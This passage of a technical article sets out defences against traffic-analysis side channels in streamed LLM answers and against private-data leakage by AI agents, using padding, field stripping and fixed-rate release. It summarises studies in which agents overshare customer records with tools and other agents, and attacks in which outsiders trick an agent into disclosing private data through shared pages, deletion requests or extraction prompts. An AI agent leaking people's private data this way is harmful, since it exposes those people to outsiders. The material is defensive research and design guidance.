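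Developers can avoid most of this overhead by limiting how many tokens go into a chunk. If no chunk holds more than 32 bytes of text, constant padding to 32 bytes gives packets of about 123 bytes, some 29% larger than the original 95 bytes. That overhead is close to that of random padding, and constant padding hides chunk sizes completely. However, when the model produces more text than fits, the server has to split it or carry the rest into the next chunk, which adds chunks or delay.

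Padding has to cover the whole packet. Wei and colleagues also padded every token to the same length but let the number of tokens per packet vary. This stopped the attack that relies on token lengths, but packet size still revealed the number of tokens. When the model's wording was at the most predictable setting tested, an attack using those counts still succeeded about 40% to 50% of the time on LADE and 80% on BiLD.

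On a live service, random padding made less difference. In *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers recorded GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers with padding on and off at the same time, then trained one of their classifiers, LightGBM, on sizes and timing together. With padding, its AUPRC fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. They attribute the remaining success to timing and cumulative sizes, which padding individual tokens does not remove.

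In the study's main experiment, the same classifier scored 91.3% on the same service without padding. The score without padding therefore differed by about six points between the two collections, more than the change from padding. The padded and unpadded results can be compared only because their traffic was recorded at the same time.

The researchers concluded that the attack probably no longer poses a practical risk with padding on, and Microsoft announced the same about its own service. This may be right, because sensitive topics are rare on real networks, but the researchers reported only the AUPRC for padded traffic, not a false-positive rate. They also tested the padding against only LightGBM, although the BERT-based classifier had beaten LightGBM on this service in the main experiment.

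None of these tests included rounding up, so the argument for it is based on the arithmetic above. A builder who uses it should run the test on their own traffic.

### The padding fields that providers use

Cloudflare sends each token inside a small JSON object, and in 2024 it added a field called `p` that holds a string of random length. In its published example, the token " southern" is sent with 2 characters of padding and " a" with 29, so the shorter word makes the longer chunk. Customers did not have to change their software, which reads the fields it needs and ignores the rest. Cloudflare turned the padding on for everyone using the models it runs itself or AI Gateway, a service that relays answers from other providers. The gateway's padding covers only the path from Cloudflare to the customer, so packet sizes between the original provider and Cloudflare still depend on the provider.

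The padding in that example is the alphabet in order, followed by digits. If a server compresses its stream, repeated strings like this shrink to almost nothing, which removes much of the protection. Random characters compress much less, and a server can also leave the stream uncompressed.

OpenAI introduced a similar field, named `obfuscation`, in 2025. Microsoft later copied it on Azure, and Mistral added its own `p`. OpenAI includes the field by default and says it adds a small amount of overhead. Developers who trust the network between their application and OpenAI can save bandwidth by setting `include_obfuscation` to false. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* gives the same default and advice for the newer Responses interface, and the option remains in the current Chat Completions reference. OpenAI describes the aim as normalising payload sizes, but the padding is random,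 so an attacker can still average it out over many chunks.

The `obfuscation` field pads the link between OpenAI and the agent operator's server. If the server copies only the text into its own stream, the link to the user is not padded, and the operator has to pad it separately.

Extra fields can also break software that expects an exact format. Many companies offer services that imitate OpenAI's interface so that existing programs will work with them. According to the published code of the client library *async-openai 0.36.0* on docs.rs, some of these services, such as NVIDIA NIM, reject requests containing fields they do not recognise, so the library sends the obfuscation option only when a developer sets it. OpenAI does not include `obfuscation` in its published list of the fields in a chunk, so a client that refuses unlisted fields could fail on OpenAI's default stream.

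TLS's own padding avoids both problems, because the receiving computer's encryption software removes it before passing the data to the application. But it requires control over the server's encryption settings, which an operator may not have if another company's network handles the encrypted connection. If neither option is available, the operator can keep the standard fields, include all of them in every response, and ask client developers to ignore one extra field.

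### Total length

Padding every chunk to the same size still leaves the number of chunks visible. Turning off streaming, which Microsoft suggests to users worried about privacy, still reveals the length of the complete answer and the time it took. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang and colleagues used the length and time to identify the language a user was translating into.

The attack works because languages differ in how many bytes a sentence takes and in how many tokens a model needs for it. A model trained mostly on English splits Korean, for instance, into many small tokens. The eavesdropper computes two numbers for each request:

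output–input ratio = bytes in the answer / bytes in the request

token density = bytes in the answer / tokens in the answer

Without streaming, response time serves as a proxy for the token count. The researchers first sent the model 1,000 sentences per language to learn each language's typical values, then matched a user's traffic to the language with the closest values.

With Tower, a translation model, and ten possible target languages, the attack named the right language 48% of the time from a single request and 82.5% of the time from 50. It used the exact token counts of the request and the answer. Either count alone gave about 70% from 50 requests, so an answer's length compared with its request's length is enough to leak a good deal. The attack always identified Chinese, Russian and Korean correctly but sometimes confused related languages such as Spanish and Italian. With the model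 on a server in Oregon, the client in Ohio, and time used in place of token counts, average accuracy was 83.2%. The server handled one request at a time, which kept the timing cleaner than it would be on a busy service.

Zhang and colleagues propose padding every answer to match the longest expected output in both length and response time. This would add 93% to Tower's average response time, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages. For two other translation models that treat languages more evenly, it would add about 13%. Response size in bytes would grow by 67% for Tower and by 108% for the other two, which also support Hindi, the language with the longest text. These increases are calculated, and the researchers did not rerun the attack on padded answers.

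Padding chunks adds much less delay than this. An extra kilobyte per chunk takes under a millisecond to send on a 10-megabit connection, and the text is still sent as soon as it is ready. Padding the total time delays quick answers. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 6 seconds, and a 93% penalty would bring that to nearly 12.

Asking the model for a set length can reduce some of the variation in response size before any padding is added. In classification tasks, the length of a model's explanation hints at the category it chose. Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" and tested the attack on three highly vulnerable tasks. With GPT-4o, the attack's success fell from 88.2% to 61.9%, where guessing between the two categories would give 50%. With Google's Gemma 2, it rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%. A length instruction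 is therefore worth trying, but only a test on the model in use will show whether it helps.

The example answers that developers put in a prompt also affect how often the attack succeeds. When the examples had explanations of equal length for both categories, the attack on Gemma 2 succeeded 63% to 67% of the time across 12 tasks. Success rose to about 79% when the examples exaggerated the model's natural tendency to explain one category at greater length, and averaged 55% when they countered it. Using examples that counter the tendency adds no delay, though the model can overcorrect and write more for the other category.

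For the variation that remains, a server can keep sending chunks that contain only padding after the real answer ends, until the stream reaches a standard length. An eavesdropper can already see the size of the request, so the standard length can depend on that size, which can avoid very long streams for short questions. A marker inside the encrypted data tells the user's software where the real text stops, so the reader does not have to wait for the padding to finish. But if the software visibly reacts to the marker, for example by sending its next request immediately, the eavesdropper learns when the answer ended.

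## Removing tool results and intermediate steps from what is sent out

Padding hides the length of a reply, but the recipient can still read everything in it, and an agent's reply can contain much more than the answer. The software around the model also handles tool data, messages to other agents, notes and error reports, and some of that text can accidentally reach the user or another company. Stripping removes it before the reply is sent. This mainly prevents content leaks, but it also evens out some of the differences in length between replies.

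### What leaves besides the answer

Suppose a customer asks the support agent of an online furniture shop where her order is, and the agent looks up her record. Parts of the record could leave in any of these outputs:

| Output | Who may receive it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The user, if the software streams it to show progress | The whole customer record |
| Tool-call arguments | The company that runs the tool | Her name and phone number, in a request to a courier |
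| Message to another agent | That agent and its operator | The whole record, as background to a small task |
| Shared memory | Any agent that reads it later | A note about her payment disputes |
| Log | Staff, or an outside monitoring company | All of the above |
| Error trace (the report a program prints when it fails) | The user or the log | The failed database query, with her email address in it |
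| Reasoning (the model's working before it answers) | The user, if the interface displays it | Speculation about why her order is late |

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents overshare in this way. It covered seven channels: the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and the files an agent creates. Its 1,000 scenarios came from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, of which the task needed only 3, and any other private field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak. Five models from 2024 ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent.

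| Where private data leaked | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory that the two agents shared | 46.7% |
| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, private data leaked inside the system but did not appear in the final answer. The abstract describes this figure as the share of violations that a check on final answers would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Such a check would have missed about 60% of the runs in which data leaked anywhere.

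Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked private data least often, in 3.3% of final answers and 28.1% of messages between agents, and Mistral Large leaked it most often, in 47.5% and 96.2%. Half of the scenarios included an attack, but messages between agents leaked about as often without one, so oversharing seems to be ordinary behaviour for these models. The researchers tested only final answers, messages and shared memory at full scale. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents put private data into tool inputs 62% to 86% of the time, and logs generally leaked even more often.

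These rates use a strict definition under which an unneeded field counts as a leak even if it only passes between two agents with the same operator, so 68.8% is not the rate at which outsiders obtained private data. The oversharing is more serious when the second agent belongs to another company, or when the message ends up in a log that many people can read.

Filtering the final answer does not stop leakage through other routes. In a separate test without attacks, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that an output filter cut leakage in final answers from 48% to 1%, while leakage through messages and shared memory stayed at 31%. Tool results and intermediate steps therefore have to be removed wherever data passes from one recipient to another.

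### Stripping a customer record

As with response formats, the server should work from a list of fields to keep. For each tool, it can then follow the same steps:

1. Save the raw result in storage with its own access controls, and give it a random reference number.
2. Copy only the allowed fields into a new result, and check that each one holds a permitted value.
3. Replace everything else with a status code and the reference.
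4. Give the new result to the model, and discard the raw one from the agent's working text.
5. Make a separate version, from a separate list, for every other recipient.

The furniture shop's database might return this record:

```json
{"name":"Dana Whitlock","phone":"555-0142",
 "address":"18 Alder Row","card_last4":"4471",
 "order_status":"HELD_FRAUD_REVIEW",
 "delivery_date":"2026-12-18",
 "staff_notes":"Two payment disputes this year."}
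```

To answer a question about a late order, the model needs only this:

```json
{"status":"01","order_status":"delayed",
 "delivery_date":"2026-12-18","ref":"r-58c1e07b"}
```

The order status is on the allowed list, but its raw value would reveal the fraud review, so the server translates it into one of a few public values, such as "on time", "delayed" or "delivered".

The reference lets the agent use data it cannot see. To book a delivery, for example, the agent passes the reference to the booking tool, and the server fills in the address. The server should accept a reference only from the conversation that created it, because otherwise anyone who obtained the reference could act on the record.

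Stripping works best before the model reads the result, because the model can paraphrase anything it has read. Given the raw record, the model might tell the customer that her order is on hold while the shop looks into some recent payment problems. A filter that searches for card numbers or the exact text of the staff notes would miss that sentence, because it copies none of the fields. Given the stripped record, the model can still paraphrase the delay and the delivery date, but the customer is entitled to know both.

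Some tasks do require the sensitive text. If the agent has to use the staff notes to decide on a refund, a separate model call can read them and return one of a few fixed verdicts, such as "approve" or "refer to staff". The model that talks to the customer then sees only the verdict, which still reveals something, but much less than a free-text summary could.

### Choosing the fields by recipient

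A field that one recipient needs may be none of another's business. The shop could use these lists:

| Field | Model that answers the customer | Courier's booking agent | Fraud team's agent | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public order status | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery date | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Name and address | No | Yes | No | No |
| Staff notes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

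*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) ran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios without such lists, using teams of two to ten agents. The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But the share in which private data reached an agent that was absent from the two-agent version rose as high as 52.2%, in a hierarchical team of seven. Each added agent is another recipient and needs its own list.

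The software that connects the agents also affects how much leaks. With the same model and scenarios, the measured leakage rate was 43.4% with AutoGen and 0.3% with Google's Agent Development Kit, so builders should check what their framework forwards by default before they write filters.

Ogundoyin and Ikram then built a filter called RECONS, which detects private values in a message, checks whether the recipient may have each one, and transforms those the recipient may not have. An account number becomes another number in the same format, a name becomes a consistent pseudonym, and sensitive prose gets a vaguer wording. If none of these works, RECONS deletes the value. The researchers tested it on 405 scenarios that they had not used in development. Without a filter, 96.7% of the forbidden values got through.

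| Method | Forbidden values that got through | Permitted values that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an open-source tool that removes standard types of personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Deleting every private value the detector finds | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS, deciding by recipient | 29.3% | 94.1% |
| RECONS, with one allowed list for all recipients | 29.8% | 100% |

The gap between 94.1% and 20.5% is based on only 303 values, from the 10 scenarios that contained anything the agents were allowed to share. The reported share of permitted values that arrived with no filter is 0%, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of the measure, since nothing would have removed them. The comparison still supports the general point that deleting everything sensitive also deletes what recipients need.

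Checking the recipient improved little on a plain list of allowed fields, which let through only about half a percentage point more and kept every permitted value. The check helps when a field is acceptable for one recipient but not another. In a development test with 2,092 values that the filter should have blocked, the plain list let through 50 and the version that checked the recipient let through none. All 50 were in fields that were generally permitted, but not for that recipient. A builder with only a few agents could reasonably start with one list and add separate lists for recipients outside the company.

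Values that the detector missed accounted for 95.5% of the remaining leakage. RECONS needs a detector because agents write to each other in free text, where private values can appear anywhere. Copying named fields out of a database result needs no detector, and neither do messages between agents if the builder makes the agents fill in a fixed form. This is a strong reason to use structured messages wherever the task allows.

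### Telling the model not to leak

The cheapest defence is an instruction in the prompt. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, tried it on an agent with a tool and a small store of private items. They sent the agent 30 prompts written to extract those items, either by getting the model to put them in the arguments of a tool call or by getting it to echo the tool's result. They then added defensive instructions and repeated the attack. The scores are the share of attack prompts that extracted at least one item:

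| Model and route | No defence | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, echoed tool result | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, tool-call arguments | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, echoed tool result | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tool-call arguments | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The instructions helped in every case, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt on GPT-4o's echoed results had an independent 20% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The attackers also did not adapt their prompts to the defence. Huang and colleagues present the test as a small check, not a study of how to prevent leaks.

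For both models, instructions protected tool-call arguments less well than they protected echoed results. Similarly, a privacy prompt in the AgentLeak tests cut leakage in final answers from 48% to 19%, but only from 31% to 29% in messages and shared memory. A plausible explanation is that models treat the user as the audience for privacy purposes, and tools and other agents as part of their own workspace.

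### Outbound tool calls

When an agent sends an email, edits a shared document or queries an outside service, the data leaves through the tool call, so a filter on the agent's reply does not catch it. As a demonstration, El Yagoubi and colleagues instructed an investment agent to verify a client's bank account number with a calculator tool. In one run per model, four of the five models leaked private data through tool inputs, and none leaked any in the final answer.

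*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) showed how an outsider could exploit this without hidden instructions or compromised tools. In one attack, the outsider creates a shared page and invites the agent to fill in its section, so the disclosure looks like ordinary collaboration. In another, the outsider lists true and false statements about someone and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves are the true ones. In a third, the outsider asks the agent to reply by email with only the word "completed", while a shared page tells it to write the details there.

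The agent's prompt required it to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. The three attacks still extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, because the model often did not identify its actions as sharing and so did not start the checks.

Their defence, FlowSeal, moves the decision out of the conversation and into code that intercepts every tool call. It works as follows:

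1. Each private record carries a label saying who owns it, taken from sources such as email senders and document permissions.
2. When a tool returns one of these records, the code notes that the agent has now read it.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the code looks at the destination. Approved recipients receive it, and blocked recipients do not.
4. For an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the proposed text with the private records and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It gives no reasons, because an explanation could itself reveal something.

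An attacker can still confuse the agent, but the agent cannot skip FlowSeal's check. FlowSeal reduced leakage in the shared-page attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and kept it between 0% and 3.3% across all eight attacks tested. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best prompt-based defence. In tests with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack extracted 34.7% of private items from an agent with a prompt-based defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

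The separate model call adds delay and cost, and the agent has to wait for the verdict because it cannot take back a sent email. If each check took half a second, writing to four unknown recipients in turn would take two seconds longer. Approving frequent recipients in advance avoids the call, but then nothing checks what the agent sends them.

FlowSeal also depends on the separate model's judgement. Shim and colleagues prove that no private record can reach an unapproved recipient unless that model makes a mistake. Their design also assumes the tools are trustworthy, and it runs calls that read data before scanning what they return. A web search reads data, but its query can contain a customer's name or illness. Builders should therefore apply an allowed list to the arguments of searches and lookups as well as to messages.

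### Pattern matching or a model

Free text that has to leave the system needs a filter, which can either search for patterns or use a language model. Patterns find text with a predictable form, such as a card number. A language model can judge whether a sentence conveys a private fact in other words. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 passages:

| Method | Leaks caught | Leaks missed | Clean passages wrongly flagged |
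|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and markers | 18% | 82% | 0.2% |
| Language model | 92.6% | 7.4% | 4.8% or 6.2% |

Pattern matching did badly because most leaks were paraphrases. Of 226 leaks sorted by type, 184 had no fixed form, such as a remark that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of the diagnostic code.

Paraphrase is less common when an attacker asks for exact copies. Huang and colleagues examined 200 outputs, mostly from attacks of that kind, and found private information in 100. Only 12 of those 100 contained no exact match with a private item. Searching outputs for exact values from the record the agent has just read is therefore a useful check against deliberate extraction and takes little compute, though it would miss much of what agents leak by accident.

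The language model's false alarms matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. At a rate of 5%, an agent that sends 20 harmless messages has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Builders can reduce false alarms by using a more lenient threshold, but the model then misses more leaks. On 200 labelled examples, a lenient threshold flagged 1.2% of clean passages and missed 21.3% of leaks, while a strict one flagged 12.4% and missed 2.8%.

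Neither AgentLeak nor RECONS reports timings for its filters. A pattern search over a short message usually takes a few milliseconds at most, whereas a language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to read the message and produce a verdict. Running the pattern search on everything and the language model only on free text that leaves the company keeps most of the delay out of the agent's loop. The language model can check logs in the background because no user is waiting for them, provided that nobody can read an entry until it passes.

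Detectors also do worse on some channels than others. Before tuning, the RECONS pattern and name detectors found 85.3% of values with a fixed format in messages between agents, but only 39.2% of those in tool-call arguments. For tool calls, strictly defining what each argument may contain is likely to work better than using a detector.

### What users and developers lose

Stripping can remove information that the agent needs. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that masked private fields in messages and shared memory unless the scenario's rules allowed them in that channel. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most failures were in tasks where the agents legitimately needed to share data. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, the researchers stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task completion was only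 35% to 65%. Failed tasks also add delay, because the user or the agent has to try again.

If the server removes every trace of a web search or document lookup, users lose the citations they need to check the answer easily. The allowed list can therefore include each source's title and address. Some web addresses contain the search terms that led to them, so the server should remove everything after the page's basic address if the page still loads without it.

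Removing tool results and intermediate steps from replies takes away details that developers need to fix faults. The server can send the user a short error code and a reference, and keep the full trace in restricted storage that it clears after a fixed period. General logs need their own allowlists, or the data stripped from replies will collect there.

Reasoning should also stay on the server. Encrypting it before sending it to the client does not fully protect it, since people have recovered hidden reasoning from encrypted copies in public logs.

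### The pause that remains

Removing a tool result from the stream leaves the pause while the agent waited for it. Suppose the shop's database answers in 0.4 seconds for an ordinary order and in 3 seconds when the order triggers a fraud check. With the tool result removed, both customers may read that their order is delayed, and padding can make the two replies the same size. But the reply after a fraud check still arrives 2.6 seconds later, and an eavesdropper who has timed enough of the shop's replies can tell which customer is under review. FlowSeal does not address this, because Shim and colleagues left traffic analysis out of its scope. To hide the pause, the server also has to control when it sends data.

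## Sending the stream at a regular pace

Padding cannot hide the shop's fraud check, because the server still sends each padded chunk as soon as the model has written it. To hide timing, the server has to stop the model's pace from determining when packets go out. It can hold several tokens and send them together (batching), mix in packets with no real content (decoy packets), or send equal-sized chunks at equal intervals whatever the model is doing (fixed-rate release).

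### Batching

A server can batch tokens by count or by time. If it sends a chunk after every five tokens, an eavesdropper can no longer measure each token but can still estimate the model's speed from the gaps between chunks. Sending whatever tokens are ready every 100 milliseconds makes the gaps regular, but a faster model then produces bigger chunks, so the chunk sizes reveal its speed instead.

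The delay is easy to work out. If the model writes *r* tokens a second and the server sends them *k* at a time, the first token in each batch has to wait for the others:

longest wait = (*k* − 1) / *r*

At 80 tokens a second, sending tokens in batches of five delays the first token of each batch by 50 milliseconds and the average token by 25. The answer finishes no later than it would without batching, provided the server sends the last, partly filled batch immediately.

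*Whisper Leak* simulates batching by merging every *N* consecutive packets in recorded streams into one, adding up their sizes and gaps, and running the attack again. It concludes that batches of five or more remove most of the risk for most of the services tested. The exception was GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers, where batches of five only cut the attack's AUPRC from 98.2% to 94.8%, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

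Their measurements of services that already grouped tokens are less encouraging:

| Service | Estimated tokens per chunk | Best attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55.3 | 83.5% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 71.2% |

Qwen2.5 Plus sent nearly five tokens at a time and leaked almost as much as the services that sent one token at a time. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time and still leaked more than Nova Lite, which sent about two.

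One likely reason for the conflict is that the simulation put the same number of packets into every batch. The researchers think providers batch tokens to reduce network traffic or screen updates, not to protect privacy. A live service may send whatever tokens are ready, so its batch size would vary with the model's speed. Different models also write different answers, which may be easier or harder to tell apart. Batch size is therefore a poor guide to safety, and a builder has to rerun the attack on their own batched stream.

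Batches with a fixed number of tokens still leak some information through their sizes. Suppose token lengths are independent and average 4.5 bytes with a standard deviation of 2.5. Five tokens together then average 22.5 bytes with a standard deviation of 2.5 × √5, or about 5.6, which is a quarter of the average. A 400-token answer gives an eavesdropper 80 such batches to measure. Padding every batch to one size removes this signal. It also uses less bandwidth than padding every token, because the fixed wrapping around the text is sent only once per batch.

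Wei and colleagues tested grouping against the same attack on speculative decoding that they had used to test padding. They grouped the output of up to 20 passes of the large model, each of which produces one or more tokens. They also tested rephrased questions that the attacker had not trained on. Guessing would again be right 2% of the time.

| System | Known questions, no grouping | Known questions, 20 passes | Rephrased questions, no grouping | Rephrased questions, 20 passes |
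|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 52% | 40% | 17.6% |
| LADE | 65% | 9.2% | 14% | 5.2% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 11.2% | 20% | 4% |

The gap between updates grows in proportion to the number of passes grouped together. At 30 milliseconds per pass, grouping 20 makes new text appear every 0.6 seconds, which a reader would notice. Constant padding brought the same attacks down to chance, or close to it, without holding any text back, so it is the better choice for a leak that comes mainly from packet sizes.

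Whether a builder also needs to hide timing depends on the service. Wei and colleagues tested their attack with a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. They identified the question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% of the time from the gaps between packets alone. The timing figure fell to 6.4% when they simulated heavy load on the server. In *Whisper Leak*, however, timing alone gave almost the full score against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A builder can run the timing-only classifier from the baseline tests to find out which case applies.

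Splitting a group of tokens into separate packets does not help if the packets leave together. The server split groups this way in the long-distance test, but the attacker added up the sizes of all packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. Wei and colleagues suggest spreading the packets over the duration of a pass, limiting how many go out per pass, and carrying the excess over to later passes. They did not test this scheme, which is close to fixed-rate release.

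### Decoy packets

The server can add decoy packets without changing the real text. It sends them at random moments and in believable sizes, and the user's software discards them after decryption. An eavesdropper sees real and decoy packets in one stream and cannot easily tell which carry text.

*Whisper Leak* simulated this as well. The researchers added decoys at random intervals that averaged half the usual gap between real packets, so there were roughly two decoys for every real packet. They then tested timing and sizes separately:

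| Service | Timing only, before | Timing only, with decoys | Sizes only, before | Sizes only, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 70.4% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 63.7% | 60.9% | 87.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 79.6% | 75.9% | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 81.1% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

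The decoys obscured sizes more than timing, and they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash no useful protection. When the attack used both sizes and timing, its score on GPT-4o mini fell from 98.1% to 93.3%. Traffic typically grew to two or three times its normal volume. The researchers preferred decoys to fixed-rate release because decoys don't slow the text, and they think bandwidth constrains providers less than delay does.

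That preference makes more sense for a chatbot than for an agent. Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second and the server adds two decoys per token. An eavesdropper sees 240 packets a second while the model is writing, but only the 160 decoys when the agent stops to wait for a tool. Over a 3-second pause, that is 480 packets instead of 720, and random spacing is unlikely to hide the difference. To hide the pause, the server would have to send enough extra decoys to keep the total rate level whenever the model stops writing.

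### Fixed-rate release

Fixed-rate release sends the same amount of data at regular intervals. The server queues the model's tokens. At each tick, which comes every *T* seconds, it takes up to *k* tokens from the queue, pads them to a set size and sends them. If the queue is empty, it sends a dummy chunk of the same size. An eavesdropper therefore learns only when the stream began and how long it ran.

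A token that is ready just after a tick waits almost *T* seconds for the next tick, and the average wait is *T*/2. With ticks every 100 milliseconds, the average wait is 50 milliseconds.

The larger cost comes from the speed of the schedule, which can carry *k*/*T* tokens a second. An answer of *N* tokens needs at least ⌈*N*/*k*⌉ chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up, so sending it takes at least

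⌈*N*/*k*⌉ × *T* seconds

The model also needs *N*/*r* seconds to write the answer. If it writes at a steady speed, the total is within about one tick of the larger of these two times.

With no defence, a model that writes 80 tokens a second takes 5 seconds to deliver a 400-token answer. If the server sends 8 tokens every 100 milliseconds, the answer fills 50 chunks and still takes 5 seconds. At 4 tokens every 100 milliseconds, it fills 100 chunks and takes 10 seconds. The queue grows by 40 tokens a second while the model writes, so 200 tokens are left when it finishes, and the server needs another 5 seconds to send them.

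If the model is slower than the schedule, chunks go out partly empty, and the server can't use that space later. Suppose the model writes the first 200 tokens at 50 a second and the next 200 at 200 a second. It finishes in 5 seconds, averaging 80 tokens a second. But in the first 4 seconds each chunk carries 5 tokens instead of 8, and the remaining 200 tokens then need 25 more chunks, so the answer takes 6.5 seconds. In the reverse order it would take 5, because tokens queued during the fast start would fill the later chunks.

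A faster schedule reduces this loss. The table assumes 8 bytes of space per token and the 91 bytes of wrapping per packet seen in Cloudflare's capture.

| Schedule | Steady model | Model with a slow start | Data sent, steady model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens per 100 ms | 10 s | 10 s | 12.3 KB |
| 8 tokens per 100 ms | 5 s | 6.5 s | 7.8 KB |
| 12 tokens per 100 ms | 5 s | 5.7 s | 9.4 KB |

Sending the same answer one token at a time without padding would take about 38 kilobytes, because each token would need its own wrapping. Fixed-rate release can therefore use much less bandwidth than ordinary streaming for text. Releasing 8 tokens every 100 milliseconds uses about 22% more bandwidth than sending unpadded batches at the same pace.

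The schedule has to stay fixed once the stream begins. A server that speeds up when its queue grows, or slows down when the model falls behind, reveals the model's speed through the traffic. The builder can use the baseline logs to choose a rate somewhat above the model's usual pace and apply it to every request. The timer should also run separately from the model, so that a busy processor does not delay the ticks in ways that reveal the model's activity.

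A slow schedule matters less to a person reading the answer than to software that must wait for all of it. A person reading at 250 words a minute needs over a minute for a 400-token answer, so receiving it in 10 seconds instead of 5 hardly affects them. The software loses the full 5 seconds on every call, or 100 seconds over 20 calls in sequence.

This scheme does not suit large files. A 2-megabyte image, sent in 64-byte pieces ten times a second, would take about 52 minutes. Delivering it in 5 seconds would require 40-kilobyte pieces, and a short text answer would then also use 2 megabytes. It is more practical to send the image separately and accept that an eavesdropper can see that one was sent.

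### Covering pauses and endings

When the server sends on a schedule, a tool call no longer leaves a gap in the stream. The server fills a 3-second pause with 30 dummy chunks, one every 100 milliseconds, which total less than 5 kilobytes. The dummy chunks don't make the user wait longer.

Dummy chunks in the pause are not enough on their own, because a longer pause makes a longer stream. Suppose each of the furniture shop's replies takes 1 second to send, after a lookup of 0.4 seconds or, with a fraud check, 3 seconds. If the server stopped at the end of the text, one stream would last 1.4 seconds and the other 4, and an eavesdropper could read the result of the fraud check from the duration. So the server runs both streams to the same length, say 5 seconds:

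| | Dummy chunks during the lookup | Chunks with text | Dummy chunks after the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 4 | 10 | 36 | 50 |
| Fraud check | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The ordinary customer has the full reply after 1.4 seconds and doesn't notice the remaining chunks. Sending them uses bandwidth and keeps the connection open, which is a small burden for one customer. An operator with 100,000 streams open at once would send a million packets and 155 megabytes every second, much of it padding.

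As with padding the total length, this protection fails if the next request goes out before the stream ends, because it shows that the real reply has already arrived. This happens only occasionally with people, since most take a while to read and type, but it happens at every step with an agent whose tools run on the user's own computer. The software can wait for the stream to end before sending the request, but then the dummy chunks add delay. If each call takes 5 seconds and the standard stream lasts 10, waiting adds 5 seconds to every step.

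Running the tools on the operator's servers avoids most of this overhead. The user's computer then sends one request and receives one continuous stream from the start of the task to the final answer, while all model and tool calls take place on the servers. A 20-minute task at the same pace needs 12,000 chunks, or about 1.9 megabytes.

### Traffic that a paced answer does not cover

Pacing the model's output doesn't hide the data that agents send. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the size of outgoing bursts, which are the agents' requests to the model, was the measurement that most helped their classifier identify what a team of agents was working on. This held for both of the team structures they tested. Many agents resend their whole working text with each model call, so the growth from one request to the next can reveal the size of the latest tool result. If an outsider can see the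 link between the agent and its model provider, the agent has to pad and pace its requests as well.

Small batches do not hide the pattern of an agent's work either. AgentPrint divides a session into 1,800 time slices, which last 100 milliseconds each in a 3-minute session, so batching for 50 milliseconds would barely change the counts. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers often combine tokens written within a short time and pad them to a multiple of a fixed size, such as 32 bytes. If ChatGPT was doing this when they made their recordings, AgentPrint succeeded despite it.

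Zhang and colleagues list dummy packets, batching and traffic shaping as possible defences for agents. They mention an initial analysis of all three in their supplementary materials, but the published appendices give no results from it, and they call a full evaluation an open challenge. *Whisper Leak* did not test fixed-rate release. The case for using it on agents therefore comes from the arithmetic above and older work on web browsing.

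### What similar defences cost on the web

Researchers have studied regular pacing for more than a decade as a defence against website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses which site someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic. Much of this work concerns Tor, a network that hides users' identities by relaying their traffic through several computers. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, collected figures on the price:

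| Defence | How it works | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
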